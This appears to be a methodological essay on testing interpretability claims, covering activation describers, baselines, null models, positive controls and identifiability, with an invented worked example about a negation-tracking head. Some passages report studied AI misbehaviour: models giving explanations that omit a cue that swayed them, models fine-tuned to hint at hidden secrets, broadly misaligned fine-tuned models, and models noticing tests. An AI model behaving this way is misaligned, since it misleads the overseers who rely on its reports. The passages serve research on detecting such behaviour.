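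On an established benchmark, the describer might have to name the currency of the United States from activations produced by text about that country. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the describer received only the text and the question, without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describer, the baseline averaged 64%, LIT 64% and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. Patchscopes did worst even though it got one attempt per question for each layer of the describer and needed only one to be right.

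They then tested whether the activations contained enough of the text to explain LIT's score. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions. It averaged 64%, the same as LIT. The benchmark therefore cannot show that a describer has found anything in the activations beyond the input text.

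Singh and colleagues used a similar baseline to challenge an earlier claim about introspection. In the experiment behind that claim, a model received sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

### Invented people and their favourite foods

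Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of people who do not exist, to separate the target's knowledge from the describer's. Each person had six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. In the original version, the attributes fitted the stereotypes suggested by the person's name. A second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used invented names and attributes. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six attributes.

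| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT identified the country 72% of the time in the original version and 3% in the shuffled one. When the describers were given activations from the shuffled target, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests the answers were based mostly on the names. Patchscopes' 12% comes largely from sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and its many attempts help.

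Li and colleagues also did the reverse, training the describer on fantasy people that the target was not trained on. A describer that only translated activations should then have failed, but Patchscopes averaged 37% and LIT 27%, slightly more than when both models had been trained on such people (35% and 24%). Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this experiment, so guessing explains some of these scores, but the target's knowledge clearly did not raise them.

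The zeros in the fantasy version are weaker evidence, because a describer may be unable to produce an invented word it has never seen, and a target that can answer a question correctly may not have the answer in its activations at the layers examined. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from a target that had learned about fantasy people, it averaged only 25%. A probe that clearly succeeded would have been a positive control, showing that the activations contained answers the describers missed.

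### Later methods and the test without access

Later systems train the describer more thoroughly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer many kinds of questions about a target model's activations, then tests it on information absent from the input text. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), such oracles can recover facts that the target acquired through fine-tuning, which they could not do by inference from the input text alone. But if researchers also fine-tune the oracle on activations from such a target, it can fail to detect the concept they want it to find. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore poor evidence that the target lacks it.

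*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) still says that oracles are hard to evaluate partly because they may answer by reconstructing the input text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) deliberately built a system that works this way. One model reconstructs the text from an activation, and a second answers from the reconstruction alone. This system outperformed existing models that describe activations across six kinds of text, so a system can score high on those tests by recovering only the input text.

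A cleaner test keeps the text and the describer fixed and changes only the model being described. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three copies of a model, each of which researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The same describer, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each copy, so neither the text nor the describer's own knowledge can explain the differences.

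That describer was a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the design at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model turns an activation h into a description, another turns the description back into an activation ĥ, and training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. Suppose the first model writes "a French lawyer" when, and only when, the text is by a German lawyer. The second model can learn to reconstruct the right activation from that phrase, and the pair will get a perfect score for a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that nothing in the training objective forces descriptions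 to be faithful, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes.

Autoencoders have nevertheless beaten some baselines that lack access to a model's internals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to detect models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. The autoencoders did better than a method without that access, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had Qwen3-8B infer facts about writers, such as the native language of someone writing in English, from either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

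This is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found on the older benchmark. Reconstructing the text is not enough to explain it, because Qwen did worse when given the text itself. But the describer is a copy of Qwen that was trained further, so it may have recovered parts of the text and worked out the native language itself. Training an equally large model to write the same kind of description from the text alone would test this.

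## Choosing the alternatives and designing the test

Many of the disputes in these cases were about the comparison rather than the measurement. Critics objected that a random network had received the same image, that random circuits had the wrong sizes, or that a control question had an answer too certain to change. Researchers can address many of these objections before they run an experiment. They state the claim, list other hypotheses that predict the same evidence, and look for a measurement for which the hypotheses predict different results. They then fix the statistic and threshold, and add null models and a positive control. After the experiment, they report which hypotheses are still possible.

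### A worked example: a head that tracks negation

In an invented example, a language model with 144 attention heads answers yes or no to prompts such as "The door is not locked. Is the door locked?" A researcher ablates each head in turn on 400 sentences. Ablating head H lowers accuracy from 96% to 71% on negated sentences but only to 94% on plain ones, the largest gap for any head. H also attends strongly to the word "not". The researcher concludes that H tracks negation.

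This claim is too vague for an experiment to disprove. A more precise version is that H's output at the last word encodes whether the sentence's main clause is negated, and that later layers use this information to choose the answer. If so, replacing H's output in a run on "The door is locked" with its output from a run on "The door is not locked" should move the answer from yes towards no.

Other accounts imply the same result. H might respond to the word "not" regardless of what it applies to, or it might raise the score of "no" after any negated statement, regardless of the question. The researcher therefore needs sentences for which these accounts imply different results. The table shows how each swap should change the model's score, which is the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes". The last column gives invented results, averaged over 200 new sets of sentences about other objects.

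| Sentence that supplies H's output | Tracks negation | Detects "not" | Promotes "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door is not locked | Up | Up | Up | +1.9 |
| The door is never locked | Up | No change | Up | +1.6 |
| The door, not the window, is locked | No change | Up | No change | +0.3 |
| The door is not locked (asked "Is the door unlocked?") | Down | Down | Up | −1.2 |

The swap in the first row is the obvious experiment, but it cannot help the researcher choose, because all three accounts agree on it.

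Before running the swaps, the researcher defines two statistics. The word contrast is the change for "never" minus the change for "not the window". The question contrast is the fall in the score when the question asks whether the door is unlocked. Each must be at least 1.0, a quarter of the usual difference in score between negated and plain sentences, with a p-value below 0.05. The word contrast turns out to be 1.3 and the question contrast 1.2. Because H must pass both tests, the researcher does not need to correct for running two, as would be necessary if passing either one were enough.

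Fixing these numbers in advance makes it harder to weaken the claim later to fit the result. A researcher who found a word contrast of 0.6 might otherwise write that H "contributes to" negation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds in interpretability because a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

The researcher found H by searching through 144 heads, so a fair null distribution has to include that search. The researcher shuffles the labels "negated" and "plain" among the original 400 sentences, picks the head that now has the largest gap, and measures both contrasts for that head. Out of 199 shuffles, four give a word contrast of at least 1.3 and two give a question contrast of at least 1.2. Counting the original labeling along with the shuffles, the p-values are 5/200 = 0.025 and 3/200 = 0.015.

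As a positive control, the researcher makes 20 copies of the model and alters a different head in each to carry a negation signal with contrasts of 1.5. The test detects 18 of the 20 signals, but only six when the contrasts are 1.0. If H had failed the test, the failure would have been good evidence against a signal with contrasts of 1.5 but not against one with contrasts of 1.0.

H passes, so the researcher can report that it does more than detect "not" or promote "no". But an earlier layer might work out whether the sentence is negated, and H might only pass the result along. H might also respond to a short list of negating words, which the researcher could test with "It is false that the door is locked". And since the first swap moved the score by 1.9 out of the usual 4.0, other components probably carry part of the signal.

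### Questions, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability in terms of a set of questions, a set of candidate explanations and a measure of error, and applies these three choices to interpretability studies in general. For head H, the questions are the four swaps, weighted equally, and the candidate explanations are the three accounts. The error can be the absolute difference between the predicted and measured changes.

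Suppose "up" means +2 and "down" means −2. On the first swap alone, all three accounts are off by 0.1. Over all four swaps, the average error is 0.40 for tracking negation, 1.05 for detecting "not" and 1.00 for promoting "no". The lowest error also shows whether any account is adequate. If it had been 1.5, even the best account would have been poor.

Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But none of the accounts of H is perfect, so a fifth swap could produce a tie or put a different account ahead.

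The framework distinguishes four ways a study can go wrong, each with a different remedy. If the estimate is noisy, testing more sentences helps. If all the candidate explanations fit badly, the researcher needs new ones. If several fit equally well, the researcher needs new questions or a narrower set of candidates. The researcher may also have measured something other than what the claim is about, for example by treating a drop in accuracy after ablation as evidence for "tracks negation".

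Several familiar scores fit this description. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average error when the questions are interchange interventions, all weighted equally, and each answer is either right or wrong. For a probe, the questions are about labels on ordinary inputs, and the candidates might be the set of all linear maps. Researchers who use these scores have therefore made the three choices, often without saying so.

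A researcher using the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. For example, if the first swap counted for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the three accounts of H would have nearly the same error. Méloux and colleagues ask only that researchers report the choice, so that readers can see it is an assumption. They do not expect every paper to use the notation, but think researchers should be able to state the three choices if asked.

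### Finding an experiment on which rivals disagree

Scientists in other fields have worked on this problem for decades. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025), which concerns models in biology, describes the basic approach as choosing the experiment that makes the models' predictions differ most. The choice should also account for noise. Suppose the predictions of the negation and "not" explanations differ by 2 points for both the "never" swap and the "window" swap, but the change in score varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the "never" swap and 2 for the "window" swap. The "window" swap then needs 16 times as many sentences for the same precision.

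When there are many candidate explanations, a program can choose the test. *ATLAS* (2026) fits a group of models to an agent that learns from rewards, then searches for the sequence of rewards on which the models disagree most. It measures disagreement by simulating each model's behaviour and calculating how much more likely that behaviour is under the model that produced it than under the others. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026) applies a similar idea to a dispute about whether early sensory neurons represent only the incoming evidence or combine it with prior expectations. It also allows for mixtures of the two, which matters for neural networks because they often run several procedures at once.

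Distinguishing the accounts sometimes takes two interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a region on both sides of the mouse brain that stays active while the animal waits to make a movement. Each side might maintain this activity by itself, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered, which could have happened with or without help from the other side. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and that connections between them let one restore the other.

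Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this reasoning into a procedure that can end with a guarantee:

1. List every candidate that fits the existing observations.
2. Run the cheapest permitted intervention on which at least two candidates disagree.
3. Discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
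4. Repeat until no intervention within a cost limit separates those that remain.

If the true explanation was on the list, every remaining candidate predicts the correct result for every permitted intervention within the limit. Several candidates may remain, but they no longer differ on any question the researcher planned to test.

One test of the procedure used networks that read images of three coloured digits. In the images available to the procedure, large digits were always reddish and small ones greenish, so those images alone could not show whether a network read colour or shape. By recolouring or replacing digits, the procedure identified what each network responded to within the set limit, after an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

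### Rivals nobody has thought of

The guarantee fails if the true account is missing from the list, and the procedure cannot detect that it is missing. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the signal from one digit bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. When the permitted interventions included setting that unit directly, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended with a false guarantee. The procedure only tries interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and here they all predicted the same wrong result.

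The remedy is to spend some of the budget on interventions chosen at random. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the false guarantees. A search that chose all its interventions at random did so in 97% of runs, but on the other networks it cost about eight times as much as the targeted search. If the remaining candidates are jointly wrong on a share ρ of interventions, the number of random checks needed to catch the mistake with probability 1 − β is at most about

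ln(1/β) / ρ.

A 95% chance of catching an error that affects one intervention in ten requires about 30 checks. For head H, the researcher could swap its output between random pairs of sentences and compare the results with the negation account's predictions. An unexpected result would show that the researcher has overlooked an explanation, though it wouldn't identify which one.

### Nulls that are too easy or too hard to beat

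A null can be so weak that beating it means little. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained versions of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow the fly's wiring. Dhawan kept only the cell types known from anatomy to belong to the motion pathway and counted how many of eight kinds of motion-detecting cells still had roughly their usual preferences. The anatomical set beat all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 of the 50 versions. But 989 of the 1,000 random sets scored zero, so a score of one was usually enough to beat them all. The anatomical set met the actual criterion of at least six out of eight in only four versions.

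A set found by search is a better alternative here. Dhawan added cell types one at a time to a core of 21, each time keeping the one that helped most. This search met the criterion in 25 versions, after a median of seven additions. The anatomical set, which has 11 types beyond that core, does better than chance, but smaller sets can do better still.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows that even a carefully matched null can be too weak. The study added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three language models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, but they rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. To test whether the explanation still drew on the cue, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the activations that identified which option the expert had named.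 In all three runs on one model, intervening along this direction had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction matched to the geometry of the activations.

Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way but with the cue labels scrambled. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and the general sensitivity of the activations, not from which option the cue named. The comparison with a random direction had not revealed this because it involved no fitting. The shuffled search for head H follows the same principle.

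Two interventions that look equal can also differ in size. Suppose a researcher removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction of length 1. For the activation (3, 4), this changes the activation by 3 if the direction is (1, 0) and by 4 if it is (0, 1). Eftekharizadeh therefore recommends measuring the changes an intervention actually makes. In a fourth model, one comparison passed the test, but the real and control interventions differed in size, so the result has more than one explanation.

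Other nulls are too hard to beat because they keep the mechanism. In the negation example, two of the 199 shuffled searches pick H again, and they make up half of the four that matched H's word contrast. Randomly rotating a layer's activations is a sensible null for a claim about single neurons, since it mixes them together. It is useless for a linear probe, because a new probe can learn the rotated direction and score the same. A copy of the network from halfway through training may also be too hard to beat, since it may already contain the mechanism.

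A test has to accept genuine explanations as well as reject nulls, because a test that rejects everything will also reject every null. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found that an empty description of a physical system can pass a standard test, and added the requirement that a description preserve chosen measurable quantities. On 24 artificial systems, the stricter test rejected all 72 nulls and accepted all 24 correct descriptions. When a program had to find the descriptions itself, 17 of the 24 passed. On 129 chaotic systems, the test always rejected the empty description, but the program found no useful description that passed, so these results show that the test is strict without showing that it would accept a good description.

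### What to match, and how much to tune

Dhawan also compared flyvis with convolutional networks trained to estimate motion in the same film clips. The comparison measured the smallest change to a moving pattern that reversed the direction a network reported, as a share of the pattern's contrast. At a contrast of 0.5, this was 0.27 for flyvis and 0.14 for a convolutional network with the same number of parameters. But convolutional networks with about 50,000 and a million parameters both reached 0.19, so the first comparison alone doesn't show that the fly's wiring makes the model twice as robust. At the two lowest contrasts, the largest convolutional network did slightly better than flyvis, though only two training runs were available.

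Both comparisons have limits. Flyvis uses only 734 parameters for about 1.5 million connections because cells of the same type share parameters, so a rival with the same number of parameters may be much smaller in other ways. The networks also differ in how they handle time, how they produce their output and how they were trained, so Dhawan does not attribute the gap to wiring. A closer control would shuffle the wiring of flyvis itself and train the shuffled network in the same way.

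Unequal training is another common flaw. A researcher may spend much longer tuning a favourite explanation than its rival. Here, the convolutional networks had 30,000 training steps and flyvis had 250,000, but the convolutional networks were no worse at the task. The smallest one had an average error of 1,099, compared with 1,133 for flyvis and 1,210 for always reporting no motion, even though flyvis may have trained on many of the test clips. Flyvis's extra training could still have affected its robustness, which these errors do not measure.

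A researcher can also choose a rival that was bound to fail. Suppose the researcher showed that H tracks negation better than it tracks sentence length. Nobody had a reason to think H tracked sentence length, and that hypothesis does not explain why ablating H harms negated sentences. A useful rival must explain the evidence that suggested the original claim. It would also help to ask someone who favours the rival to specify and tune it.

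Written predictions make a biased choice easier to spot. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions of flyvis would share an illusion that makes flies turn in response to a motionless pattern of light and dark. Only three versions showed the illusion for each orientation of the pattern, and none showed it for both. Dhawan reported this failure, though the predictions had no external timestamp.

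### Testing 141 hypotheses

The choice of null matters even more when researchers test many ideas. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Each gene has a position in scGPT's activations, and most of the hypotheses were about whether the arrangement of these positions reflects which genes regulate which others. The study used five nulls.

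| Null | Simpler explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the numbers that make up the genes' positions | Any set of numbers like these would show the pattern |
| Shuffle the labels for which genes regulate which | The score reflects how common regulation is in the data |
| Give each gene new neighbours but keep their number | The pattern depends only on how many neighbours genes have |
| Shuffle labels only among pairs with similar joint activity and numbers of neighbours | Genes that are active together lie close together anyway |
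| Use the highest threshold set by any of the other nulls | Any one of these explanations is enough |

About 70 hypotheses clearly failed, 30 were inconclusive and 40 looked positive. Roughly 27 of the 40 beat the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison.

If no hypothesis were true, 141 independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce about seven false positives. Far more hypotheses passed (27), but the tests were not independent. The AI system proposed new hypotheses after seeing earlier results on the same data, so it could follow up patterns that arose by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.00035, which the Monte Carlo test can produce only with at least 2,819 nulls per hypothesis. The study used between 20 and 200. Instead of correcting, it repeated tests across tissues and on genes left out of the fitting, which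 guards against some chance findings but does not replace a correction.

Large effects were no more likely than small ones to hold up against the nulls. Kendiukhov measured how much a pattern improved the chance of ranking a regulatory pair of genes above another pair. One hypothesis raised this chance by 0.112, among the largest improvements in the study, but beat its nulls in only one of six combinations of tissue and test set. In another line of work, adding more biological annotations increased the improvement from 0.094 to 0.134, but the result went from beating the nulls in every combination to beating them in none. The annotations overlapped with what the nulls preserved, so the nulls improved as well.

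The strictest null is not always the most informative. Loops in the arrangement of genes were more pronounced than in shuffled positions in at least 11 of 12 layers, but no test was significant against a stricter null that randomly gave each gene new neighbours. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours. But if so, they should have stood out against the null that replaced those neighbours. The loops may instead follow from the number of neighbours, or the random rewiring may have created many loops of its own.

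### Guarantees for a measured score

Researchers often watch results come in and stop when the score looks good, but an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if they fixed the number of runs beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple 95% interval after a planned 2,000 runs extends 0.030 on either side of the average, while the corresponding interval that allows checking after every run extends 0.070. A method that also accounts for how little the scores vary produced an interval extending only about 0.005 on either side in the paper's tests on GPT-2 small.

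Those tests used circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification. Restoring the 13 heads in a run on an altered prompt recovered 97.2% of the model's usual preference for the right name, and the efficient method needed 357 runs to establish that the true average was at least 95%. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% and passed the same threshold after 840 runs. The guarantee means that both scores can be trusted, but it doesn't show which circuit better describes the mechanism.

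A guarantee also applies only to the mix of interventions the researcher sampled. Asiaee simplified a small digit-reading network by merging half of the 512 units in one layer into the rest. The simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but only 55.9% of the time when that chance was 50%. The method lets a researcher sample more of the interventions that seem likely to cause failures, then reweight the results so that the final figure still describes the original mix.

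Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations on the same inputs and interventions, because the difference between them then varies less. A researcher who tests several explanations and reports only the best should also apply a Bonferroni correction.

### Objections to statistical testing

Some researchers see interpretability mainly as a way to generate ideas, and such exploratory work would suffer if every observation needed a null. Méloux and colleagues agree and exclude it from their framework. But an idea often becomes a finding without any further test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions how often researchers lack ideas. People who audit a model usually suspect common causes already, such as the model noticing that it is being tested, and need help deciding which suspicion is right. The paper proposes asking a language model for its top five hypotheses about a puzzling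 behaviour and checking whether they include the cause that an interpretability tool found. If they do, researchers did not need the tool to think of that cause.

Another objection is that bad results come from bad methods, so researchers should improve the methods instead of adding statistics. This objection has considerable merit, since a single well-chosen intervention could separate the two copying nodes, which no amount of data on ordinary inputs could do. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the size of probes, were themselves statistical. Researchers also need a test to show that a new method is better than the old one.

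Simplicity is a third way to choose between explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) connect understanding with compression. In their view, a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly and to predict new ones. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also require an explanation to match both the network's intermediate steps and its outputs.

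Preferring the simpler explanation is a reasonable way to choose among explanations that fit equally well, but it can favour the wrong one when there is little evidence. "H detects the word 'not'" is simpler than "H tracks negation" and explains the first swap just as well. Only the other sentences count against it. Méloux and colleagues accept a preference for simplicity as long as researchers present it as an assumption. They similarly argue that even if a network carries out one definite algorithm, as some believe, the evidence still has to single it out.

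Engineers who care only whether the explanation of H is useful, not whether H really tracks negation, still need a comparison. If strengthening H's output raises accuracy on negated sentences from 80% to 86%, but strengthening a random head's output by the same amount raises it to 85%, the explanation has contributed at most one percentage point of the gain.
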